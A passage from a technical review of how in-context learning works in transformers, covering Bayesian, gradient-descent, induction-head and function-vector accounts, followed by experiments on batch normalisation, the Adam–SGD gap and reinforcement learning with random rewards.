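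In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran the test on six language models: Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 billion weights each, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the simplest experiment, each model saw 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, then generated 25 or 100 more. Falck and colleagues compared the results with the range that a Bayesian model would produce. Most models stayed within the range over 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more of them drifted outside it over 100.

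Small errors have more chances to add up in longer runs. If a model departs from Bayesian behaviour with a probability of only 1% at each toss, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 tosses and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this and mostly rely on shorter runs. Their experiment with numbers drawn from a bell curve gives stronger evidence against Bayesian behaviour, because every model they tried except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property after 100 observations and only 50 generated numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short descriptions of patients with and without a symptom and a disease.

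A separate check measured uncertainty, which should shrink at a known rate as a Bayesian model sees more data. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the right rate but didn't match it.

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Their result does falsify the claim that language models do exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, but Xie and colleagues' explanation doesn't strictly require this. Order matters in Xie and colleagues' artificial documents, as it does in real ones, so even a perfect Bayesian predictor of such documents could respond to the order of the examples in a prompt. In 2021 they reported that their own networks did so, as real language models do. The martingale test therefore counts more against using language models for statistical inference than against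 the idea that they infer what kind of text they are reading.

### What "Bayesian" can still mean

A direct reply came from Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They concede that exact equivalence fails and propose measuring how much the failure costs. Let $b_t$ be the Bayesian prediction at step $t$ and $q_t$ the model's. If the data really come from the Bayesian model, the language model's expected extra loss over $n$ steps is

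$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_y b_t(y)\,\log\frac{b_t(y)}{q_t(y)}\right]$$

The inner sum is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they diverge. Chlon and colleagues also split the extra loss into two parts. One remains even after averaging the model's predictions over all orders of the examples, and the other comes from using a single arbitrary order.

They tested two Qwen2.5 language models on random sequences 256 symbols long. With two possible symbols, the extra loss per prediction, relative to the Bayesian answer, was 0.020 bits for the model with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion. Predicting 68% where the Bayesian answer is 60% adds about 0.020 bits of loss. The smaller model was further from the Bayesian answer when it had to continue a list of number pairs related by a noisy straight line. Its extra loss on that task fell from 0.39 bits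 after 25 pairs to 0.13 after 100.

A small extra loss means that the predictions are good, but methods other than Bayesian inference can predict well too. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the models with a predictor that uses only the frequencies observed so far, and found the models closer to the Bayesian answer, especially after few observations. This is a weak baseline because it gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't yet appeared. Their other supposedly non-Bayesian baseline adds one to every count before calculating the frequencies. That is the rule from the coin example, which is exactly Bayesian if every bias is considered equally likely, so it can't show whether a non-Bayesian method would do as well.

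Small transformers provide a cleaner case. If a network trains on sequences that each come from a randomly drawn task, Bayesian prediction gives the lowest possible average loss, so a well-trained network should approximate it. But comparing predictions doesn't settle what the network implicitly believes about the task. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) give an example with two unknown coefficients and the single observation that they add up to about 1. One set of prior beliefs leads to a single cluster of plausible values around (0.5, 0.5), and another leads to a differently shaped distribution with the same average. The best guess for the difference between the coefficients is 0 in both cases, although values near 0 are the most likely under the first set of beliefs, while under the second the difference probably lies well above or below 0.

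To recover the beliefs themselves, Aswadi and colleagues had the network continue a sequence many times and calculated the share of ones in each completed sequence. The spread of those shares measures the network's uncertainty about the coin. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the spread closely matched the exact Bayesian answer, and with an empty prompt it matched the prior used in training. They also observed the shift from generalising to memorising that Wurgaft and colleagues explain as a trade-off between loss and complexity.

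Some recent work on language models tries to restore Bayesian behaviour. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) assumes this behaviour, so it encourages the model to generate exchangeable data, meaning data whose order doesn't matter, and filters out data that breaks the assumption. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) drops exchangeability and requires only that, when a model answers a question repeatedly and sees its earlier answers, its probabilities for the next answer don't drift in a predictable direction.

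### Gradient descent without changing the weights

The Bayesian explanation leaves open how a network would calculate its predictions. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, propose a definite calculation. Suppose the prompt contains pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ and the task is to find a number $W$ such that $Wx$ is close to $y$. The squared loss on $N$ examples is

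$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)^2$$

Starting from $W=0$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives $W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_ix_i$. The prediction for a new input $x_q$ is therefore

$$Wx_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i x_q)$$

An attention head can compute the same sum. It compares a vector from the current position, the query, with a vector from each earlier position, the key. It then uses the results to weight a third set of vectors, the values, and adds them up. If the query is $x_q$, the keys are the $x_i$ and the values are the $y_i$, the head multiplies each $y_i$ by $x_ix_q$ and adds the products. The result differs from the earlier sum only by the factor $\eta/N$.

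Take the examples 1 to 2 and 2 to 4, a learning rate of 0.4 and the query 3. Gradient descent gives

$$W=\frac{0.4}{2}\,(2\times1+4\times2)=2,\qquad Wx_q=2\times3=6$$

Attention never calculates $W$. It compares the query with the two inputs, which gives $1\times3=3$ and $2\times3=6$, and uses these to weight the two answers:

$$\frac{0.4}{2}\,(2\times3+4\times6)=\frac{0.4}{2}\times30=6$$

Both routes give 6, which is the right answer if the rule is doubling, but only because the learning rate happens to suit these inputs. If the second example were 3 to 6, the same rate would give $W=4$ and a prediction of 12, although doubling would still give 6.

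The equivalence holds for linear attention, a simplified form of attention. Ordinary attention first passes the comparisons through a softmax, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. With the values 2 and 4, a softmax head could only produce a number between 2 and 4, unless other parts of the network rescaled the result.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression tasks with ten inputs and ten examples each. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent and made nearly the same predictions. Weights halfway between the trained ones and the hand-built ones worked equally well, which is good evidence that training had found essentially the same solution. Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the loss.

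Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues had independently reached a similar idea in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022). Their construction needs several layers for each step of gradient descent and updates on one example at a time. According to a later review by Shen and colleagues, Akyürek's group found gradient descent only in small transformers, while larger ones behaved like least squares, which finds the best $W$ exactly. Von Oswald and colleagues disagreed with Akyürek's group even about networks trained only on linear regression, because they thought the larger ones still used gradient descent, with some extra processing of the data.

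### Gradient descent in a pretrained model

Some weights would make a transformer perform gradient descent, but that doesn't show that training on ordinary text produces them. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) tested this in LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion weights, by changing the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before it updates the weights, so their order makes no difference. If in-context learning is the same procedure, order shouldn't affect it either.

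Shen and colleagues gave the model eight labelled news items in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. They also fine-tuned the model on the same items, continuing its training so that its weights changed. In-context learning was far more sensitive to order than gradient descent was. It was also much more sensitive than stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two variants that order can affect. The comparison with these variants is important because Akyürek and colleagues' construction processes examples one by one, so some sensitivity to order would not have refuted it.

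Other comparisons supported the same conclusion. The model's ten most probable tokens overlapped more between two in-context runs with the examples in different orders than between an in-context run and any fine-tuned model. In-context learning also usually did better than fine-tuning on the same few examples. Fine-tuning on eight news items gave 42% accuracy, and reaching 69% took 512 items. Finally, von Oswald and colleagues' construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the attention matrices to be zero, but LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse.

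These results rule out the claim that in-context learning in LLaMA is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model by gradient descent. They are weaker evidence against the idea that some small part of the network performs gradient descent on an internal model. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned single matrices in a middle layer and a deep layer, but could not test every possible part. A transformer might also weight examples differently by position, which would make an internal version of gradient descent depend on order. Shen and colleagues accept that a more limited version of the hypothesis could be true, and call the equivalence an open question.

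The positive evidence from realistic models was also weak. Dai and colleagues had reported that in-context examples and fine-tuning change a model's internal values in similar directions. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a model of 1.3 billion weights and found a fault in the similarity measure. The measure scaled the internal values to a standard length before subtracting the starting point, which can give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25, where 1 means identical directions. The real model averaged 0.19 over six datasets, and only 0.10 with the fault corrected.

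Deutch and colleagues also added a missing comparison with untrained networks. Such networks can't learn from a prompt, so they shouldn't show the similarity if it reflects how in-context learning works. Over the five datasets reported for both, the trained model averaged 0.086 on the corrected measure and the untrained one 0.088. A second measure, based on attention patterns, was higher for the trained model, at about 0.22 compared with 0.15.

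The direction in which information flows gives a reason to expect a poor match. When a language model reads a prompt, each layer receives information only from earlier layers, whereas gradient descent on the whole model also sends information backwards, from the last layers to the first. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent that updates each layer without information from later ones. It raised the corrected averages from 0.10 to 0.17 and from 0.27 to 0.34, but these scores are still low.

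### Copying a token or passing on a task

An induction head can't complete the French word list by itself, because the prompt ends with "milk ->" and contains no "lait" to copy. Olsson and colleagues still had good reason to connect induction heads with in-context learning. When these heads form, early in training, the model suddenly gets better at using earlier text to predict later tokens, and removing the heads weakens that ability.

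Function vectors offer a more direct explanation of the word list. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about which task the examples show. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals, and record the average output of each attention head.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer show the task.
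3. While the model reads a shuffled prompt, replace the output of one head with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Choose the heads with the largest effect over many tasks, and add up their average outputs for one task.

The sum is the function vector for that task. If $\bar a$ is the average output of head $a$, and $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability of the right answer $y$ after a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, the score of the head is

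$$S(a)=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Adding the vector to a model's internal values can make the model perform the task without useful examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) found something similar at about the same time in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They read the vector from the model's internal state at the last arrow of the prompt, which is the one after "milk" in the word list.

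### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

Both explanations had evidence from ablation, but nobody had compared them on the same models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested both on 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score. For the induction score, they showed the model a random sequence of 50 tokens twice in a row and measured how much attention the head paid, during the repeat, to the token that had followed the current one the first time.

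The top 2% of heads by induction score were mostly different from the top 2% by function-vector score. The two sets had no overlap in seven of the models and between 5% and 15% in the rest. However, the scores were correlated. In most of the models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. An experimenter who removes the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove heads that carry function vectors, and wrongly attribute all the damage to the loss of induction.

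In their first ablations, Yin and Steinhardt didn't allow for this. They selected between 1% and 20% of all heads, replaced each one's output with its average over many tasks, and tested the model on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing function-vector heads did the most damage, but removing induction heads still did more than removing random ones. They then repeated the ablations, sparing any head in the top 2% for function vectors when they removed induction heads, and any head in the top 2% for induction when they removed function-vector heads.

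| Measure | Removing only induction heads | Removing only function-vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy, models above 1 billion weights | About the same effect as removing random heads | Large drop |
| Few-shot accuracy, model with 70 million weights | Similar effect to removing function-vector heads | Similar effect to removing induction heads |
| Gain in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens, models above 345 million weights | Larger effect | Smaller effect, though the gap narrows in bigger models |

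The last row explains most of the disagreement with the older work, because Olsson and colleagues used that measure rather than few-shot accuracy. Much of the earlier work also used small models, in which both kinds of head matter.

A later experiment suggests why the two measures diverge. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applied the same exclusion rule and recorded the damage at each position in a text. Removing function-vector heads hurt early predictions more, but the damage soon levelled off. The damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position, presumably because a longer text contains more to copy. The older measure is the difference between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens, so it barely detects a head that identifies the task early and then helps equally at both positions.

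The comparison favours function vectors in one respect. Yin and Steinhardt chose the function-vector heads for their effect on the right answer in few-shot prompts, but chose the induction heads for where they attend in random text. They tested the model on different tasks from those used to choose the heads, which prevents the most obvious circularity, but heads that help with one set of few-shot tasks are likely to help with another. The finding about induction heads doesn't have this problem. If induction heads drove few-shot learning in the larger models, removing them should have done more damage than removing random heads, regardless of the result for function-vector heads.

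The exclusion rule also leaves the overlapping heads unassigned. Some of them might contribute through induction, but an experiment that keeps them intact can't show this.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven of the models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had begun with high induction scores, which then declined. They found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction might be a simple mechanism that helps the network learn a better one. Few-shot accuracy began to rise about when induction heads formed, which fits this suggestion but doesn't establish that one caused the other.

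### Training a model with less reason to copy

If induction is a necessary step toward in-context learning, a model that hardly learns to copy should do poorly on few-shot tasks. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained such a model from scratch. Whenever a pair of tokens recurred in the text, they left its second token out of the loss, so the model was not trained to predict it. This removed 31.7% of the training signal. The comparison model also had 1 billion weights and was trained on the same text in the ordinary way.

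The intervention impaired copying, as intended. By the end of training, accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66% lower than in the ordinary model. At step 5,000, accuracy was 93.7% in the ordinary model, 93.5% in a control model with the same number of tokens omitted at random, and 13.3% in the model with targeted omissions.

Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks whose answers have to come from outside the prompt's examples, such as naming capitals or translating words. The ordinary model averaged 20.6%, and the model trained with less reason to copy averaged 19.5%. But some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance, and a model can score by copying it. When no example shared the right answer, the ordinary model fell to 15.1%, while the other model scored 22.1%. The other model learned these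 tasks at about the same stage of training as the ordinary one, and heads carrying function vectors still formed in it and still mattered for the tasks.

This is strong evidence against the idea that few-shot learning cannot develop until strong induction heads suddenly appear. The model still had some weak induction heads, however, which might have been enough for function vectors to start forming, so the result doesn't show that a network could do without induction. A stricter version, which also left out near-repetitions such as the same word with and without a space, cut copying by 89%. When the examples didn't contain the right answer, that model beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks that showed a clear difference. The main results come from one training run of each kind, and all the scores are low, as expected for models of this size.

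### Adding more to copy

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried the opposite intervention, giving models extra practice at copying to see whether they became better at few-shot tasks. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with short snippets, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse, or used both directions. The snippets were common at the start of training and gradually disappeared. Every model of a given size used the same amount of computing, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

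On 14 standard benchmarks, the snippets made almost no difference. At 1 billion weights, the best version with snippets averaged 24.3%, while the model trained only on natural text averaged 24.2%. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the snippets again made little difference at the two smaller sizes, but the largest model did better without them. Models trained only on natural text also predicted ordinary text better at every size.

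Sabry and Belz then removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. The table gives the percentage change in the average score on the 19 simpler tasks:

| Weights | Natural text only: induction heads removed | Natural text only: random heads removed | With forward copies: induction heads removed | With forward copies: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
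| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

At every size, the models trained only on natural text depended more on their strongest induction heads. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can make a mechanism easier to detect without making the model rely on it. They suggest that the snippets produced several heads that could do the same job, so that losing the strongest ones mattered less.

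The two smaller sizes support this conclusion better than the largest does. In the smaller models, the snippets brought induction activity to earlier layers and slightly more heads. But at 1 billion weights, the model trained on natural text had higher early peaks and more active heads, 12 against 6 in the forward-copy version. Its better performance therefore doesn't show that stronger induction fails to help. Removing random heads also improved the smallest model by 17%, so differences of a few percentage points in this table mean little.

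The large drops in the table may not contradict Yin and Steinhardt, who found that removing induction heads hardly mattered in models above 1 billion weights. Sabry and Belz didn't spare induction heads that also carry function vectors, and some of their tasks have answers that appear in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt's first ablations, which didn't spare those heads either, had also made induction heads look important.

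### What each explanation can still claim

The Bayesian explanation can describe what small transformers predict when they are trained on tasks drawn from a known distribution. Language models come close to Bayesian predictions on simple data but deviate measurably, so for them the explanation is useful as a standard of comparison, not as an exact account. It also doesn't identify which parts of the network produce the predictions.

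The gradient descent explanation fits linear-attention networks trained on linear regression, where the match extends to the weights. *Learning without training* still lists it as a prominent hypothesis, but the similarity measures and the tests on LLaMA give little support to the strong version for models trained on text. Supporters would have to specify which part of a language model performs gradient descent, and on what loss, before anyone could test the weaker version properly.

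There is strong evidence that induction heads explain tasks in which the answer is already in the context. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial sequences of this kind. Removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance, and left one with 3 billion only somewhat better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The importance of induction heads also depends on the model's design. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, networks that gained layers during training, or ran the same layers more than once, relied on induction heads more than a standard transformer did, even for few-shot tasks. Function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks in all the models compared.

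Function vectors are the best-supported explanation of few-shot learning in larger language models when the answer isn't in the prompt. They explain how information about the task reaches the place where the model produces its answer. How the model extracts that information from the examples is much less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the underlying mechanism as poorly understood and conjectures that the vector is a weighted combination of the examples in the prompt.

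Induction may be part of the answer. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Language models can pick up this rule and apply it to new sums. The study traced this behaviour to a group of heads that each add a piece of the instruction "add one" at the equals sign. The heads are connected much like an induction circuit, but they carry over an operation from the earlier examples instead of copying a token, as an induction head would. The same groups of heads appeared in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, though some of the signals in Mistral were weaker. If other tasks work this way, induction heads and function-vector heads would be variants of one mechanism, and the question of which drives in-context learning would partly disappear.

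## Tests on batch normalisation, optimisers and random rewards

Ablating attention heads shows what a trained network depends on. Researchers can investigate why training works by removing a supposed cause, or adding more of it, and retraining with everything else unchanged. Such experiments shaped disputes about batch normalisation, the Adam optimiser and training on random rewards.

### Batch normalisation without steady inputs

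Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network so that, over each small batch of training examples, every neuron's values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The network then stretches and shifts the rescaled values by amounts that it learns:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad y=a\hat{x}+b$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the batch, and training sets $a$ and $b$.

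Networks with batch normalisation usually train much faster. Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced it, thought this was because it steadies the inputs to each layer. When the early layers change, the later layers receive different inputs and have to adjust, a problem known as internal covariate shift.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this by training an image network without batch normalisation, with it, and with random noise added after each normalisation. The noise's mean and variance changed at every training step, so the inputs to the next layer kept shifting. If batch normalisation helped by steadying these inputs, the noisy version should have lost most of the benefit. It trained almost as well as the version with ordinary batch normalisation and much better than the one without, even though its inputs were less stable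 than in either.

Random jitter differs from the drift caused by updates to earlier layers, so a network might cope with one but not the other. Santurkar and colleagues partly addressed this with a second measurement. They calculated each layer's gradient before and after updating all the layers below it. A large difference means the updates changed what the layer needed to learn. Batch normalisation often made the difference larger. In a 25-layer network without activation functions, the two gradients were almost the same without normalisation and nearly unrelated with it, yet the normalised network trained far better.

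One of their controls is less convincing. The same noise stopped the unnormalised network from training, which suggests that the noise was severe. But in the normalised network, the next normalisation layer removes part of the disturbance before it can build up, and the unnormalised network has no such correction.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss surface smoother. On a smoother surface, the gradient stays about right over a larger step, so training can safely take larger steps. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly 100 times as much along its own direction in the network without batch normalisation as in the network with it. Three other ways of rescaling the values smoothed the surface similarly and trained about as well, although they made the distributions of inputs less stable than they were without any normalisation.

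The evidence that batch normalisation helps by smoothing the loss surface is weaker than the evidence that it does not help by steadying layer inputs. Santurkar and colleagues found that smoothness and fast training occur together, but they did not run the matching experiment, which would have made the surface rough again while keeping batch normalisation.

### Taking the noise out of the Adam and SGD comparison

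Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples and moves each weight in proportion to its component of that gradient. Adam, which produces the slingshots in grokking, also divides each component by a measure of its recent size. Adam usually trains language models much better than SGD, but SGD often does well on images.

In 2020, J. Zhang and co-workers attributed the gap between SGD and Adam to noise, meaning the difference between the gradient from one batch and the gradient over the whole dataset. These errors roughly follow a bell curve in image models, but very large errors are more common in language models, so the distribution has heavy tails. One very large error can move SGD's weights far in the wrong direction, while Adam's division limits the size of the step. The evidence was a correlation between heavy tails and a large gap, but text differs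 from images in many other ways that could also explain the gap.

In *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained models on two image tasks and three language tasks. They increased the batch size roughly fourfold at a time, tuning the step size each time, until they removed the noise by computing every gradient from the whole dataset. The gap between Adam and SGD did not shrink, and it tended to grow on the language tasks. Larger batches improved Adam's progress per step but hardly improved SGD's.

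Training on the whole dataset at once takes far fewer steps per pass through the data, so Kunstner and colleagues also compared the optimisers after similar numbers of steps and found the same trend. Heavy-tailed noise is therefore not necessary for the gap between the optimisers on these tasks, though it might still affect training with small batches.

They then looked for the part of Adam that helps when there is no noise. Leaving out momentum, the update for a weight $w$ with gradient $g$ is approximately

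$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $v$ is a running average of $g^2$. If the average covers only the latest step and $\epsilon$ is zero, the fraction is 1 or −1, and every weight moves by exactly $\eta$. This is sign descent. With gradients of 0.01 and 1, SGD moves the second weight 100 times as far as the first, while sign descent moves both equally. On full batches, sign descent with momentum closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam. With small batches, it could do worse than SGD.

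This narrows down how Adam gains its advantage, but not why equal steps should suit language.

### Rare words, small batches and a joint test

In 2024, Kunstner et al. proposed that Adam outperforms SGD on language models because of rare words. A few common words make up much of any text, and many rare words make up the rest. SGD reduces the loss quickly on frequent words but slowly on rare ones, while methods like Adam and sign descent are less sensitive to this imbalance. In 2025, Srećković et al. and, separately, Marek et al. reported that SGD can match or beat Adam on transformer language models when batches are small.

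In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (June 2026), Zhang, Islamov and colleagues describe both steps in the dispute and test the candidate explanations together. They trained both transformers and other architectures on each type of data (text, images, human DNA and molecules). For every comparison, they searched for the best learning rate and momentum, and they judged the optimisers by the final training loss.

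Softmax attention was one possible reason for Adam's advantage over SGD on transformers, since transformers use it and older image networks don't. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a form of convolution in a language model of 50 million weights, Adam still did better. SGD's final loss was about 8% higher than Adam's with attention and about 10% higher without it.

The DNA experiment removed the imbalance in word frequencies. Its vocabulary consists of the four letters of DNA, which are about equally common, and a marker for unknown positions. SGD's loss was still about 11% higher. The gap was about 20% on a task with no vocabulary, in which the network predicts a number for each molecule.

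Rare classes are also not enough to give Adam an advantage over SGD. Kunstner's group had found a clear gap between the two on a set of images in which a few classes are common and most are rare. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the gap, then removed about 93% of it by modernising the vision transformer and limiting the size of its gradients, without changing the class imbalance. On a larger image collection, whose classes are also unbalanced, SGD beat Adam on a vision transformer by about 12%. That network has softmax attention too, so neither attention nor imbalance guarantees an advantage for Adam.

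Small changes to a network's design could also reverse the result. The next table starts with ResNet50, an older image network without attention, and adds features of ConvNeXt, a newer one. The data and the batch size stay the same.

| Network | Adam's final loss | SGD's final loss | SGD relative to Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.13 | 5.34 | 13% lower |
| With layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation | 7.73 | 7.16 | 7% lower |
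| Also with a smoother activation function | 6.28 | 6.31 | 0.5% higher |
| Also with convolutions that treat each channel separately | 6.07 | 6.79 | 12% higher |
| ConvNeXt | 5.96 | 6.88 | 16% higher |

In the second row, both optimisers did worse after the switch from batch to layer normalisation, so the two techniques are not interchangeable in this network. If batch normalisation helps by smoothing the loss surface, layer normalisation should smooth it much less here, and one could measure whether it does.

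Zhang and colleagues tested which layers of a language model contribute to the gap between Adam and SGD by using Adam for some layers and SGD for the rest. Using Adam only for the output layer removed 69% of the gap, and using it only for the table that represents the input tokens removed 33%. When they used Adam for both of these and the normalisation layers, about 12% of the gap remained.

The most regular pattern was that, with the number of training examples fixed, larger batches shifted the advantage from SGD towards Adam on every kind of data. The batch size at which Adam overtook SGD varied widely and was largest for images. This helps reconcile the earlier findings, since studies with different batch sizes could correctly find different optimisers to be better.

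Batch size isn't the only cause of the gap between Adam and SGD either. A transformer trained on DNA did better with Adam even at a batch size of 1, and ResNet50 trained on images did better with SGD even at 65,536. Larger batches also mean fewer training steps when the number of examples is fixed, so comparing batch sizes changes two things at once. Part of SGD's lead at the smallest batches may come from tuning, because Adam did better there when Zhang and colleagues set its two momentum parameters separately.

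Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains the gap, because the gap appears without each of the main proposed causes and can also vanish or reverse when they are present. The tests with the causes present are essential because, if attention and rare words could each produce the gap alone, removing either one would leave the gap in place, and an experimenter who only removed causes might wrongly dismiss both. The results still allow each factor to contribute in some networks.

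They also use a mathematical model to compare limits on how slowly simplified versions of SGD and Adam can make progress. The result depends on the ratio $r$ between two measures of how sharply the loss surface curves, one suited to sign descent and the other to ordinary steps. For a network with $d$ weights, $r$ lies between 1 and $d$. If $r$ is above $d^{1/3}$, which is 10 for a network with 1,000 weights, SGD has the better limit at every batch size. Below that, Adam has the better limit, either at every batch size or from some batch size upwards.

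All three patterns occurred in the experiments. This supports the model only modestly, because the model rules out just one pattern, in which Adam performs better with small batches and SGD with large ones. A much harder test would be to measure $r$ in a network first and then predict which optimiser will perform better.

### Better mathematics from coin tosses

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to each problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers whose reward was above the average for that problem.

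Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the program that checks a model's answers with a coin toss. The model Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. Training with random rewards raised its score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers and 24.1 for rewarding only certain wrong answers. Similar training mostly failed to help models from the Llama and OLMo families.

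The result is surprising because random rewards contain no information about mathematics. The training method, GRPO, gives answer $i$ an advantage of

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive. With coin tosses, the average advantage is zero for right and wrong answers alike. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, express the general point with the quantity

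$$J=1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

where $\rho^{+}$ is the share of wrong answers that receive a reward and $\rho^{-}$ the share of right answers that don't. Learning should slow down as $J$ falls and stop at zero, which is its value for a fair coin. In one study they review, a related Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, but learned nothing when the share was 50%.

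So something other than the reward must have pushed Qwen2.5-Math-7B towards right answers, or the measured gain was misleading.

### Is clipping the hidden push?

GRPO usually makes several updates from the same set of answers, and it uses clipping to keep them small. Once a token's probability is more than 20% above or below its old value, clipping removes any push further away but still allows pushes back. This limits increases for rare tokens but not for very common ones. A token that starts at a probability of 0.02 gets no further upward push once it passes 0.024, whereas the limit for a token that starts at 0.85 is 1.02, and no probability can exceed 1. According to Shao and colleagues, clipping therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

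Before training on random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Of the answers with code, 61% were right, compared with 28% of the others. After the training, the share with code rose to about 96%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score to about 59%, which would account for roughly half of the reported gain.

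Shao and colleagues tested the role of code by making every answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. With no further training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 64.4% but lowered a Llama model's from 36.8% to 15.2%. This is good evidence that writing code helps the Qwen model, and that strengthening existing behaviour can help one model and harm another. It doesn't show that clipping strengthens existing behaviour.

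To test the role of clipping, Shao and colleagues removed it in three ways, none of which gave a reliable improvement. Two avoided clipping by making only one update for each set of answers, which also meant eight times fewer updates. The third switched clipping off in the program, which is a cleaner test. Those runs were very unstable, but some still reached high scores. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in June 2025, then put clipping forward as the explanation in their February 2026 revision.

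Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with nearly the same settings and got a different result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Since both research teams saw gains without clipping, clipping can't be necessary for the gains.

Chen and colleagues go further and argue that clipping provides no useful push, because the ordinary part of an update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But this comparison ignores direction. When rewards are random, the ordinary parts largely cancel, so over $n$ answers they add up to only about $\sqrt{n}$ times the size of one, whereas a steady bias adds up to $n$ times. At a ratio of 17, a steady bias would match the random total after about 289 answers, far fewer than a training run uses. The repeated experiments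 are therefore better evidence than this calculation.

Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If 12 of 16 answers are right, correct rewards would give the right answers a combined advantage of 3, before dividing by the standard deviation. Random rewards reduce this by 3 on average, to zero. This explanation may account for why training fluctuates less in strong models, but not for why their accuracy would rise.

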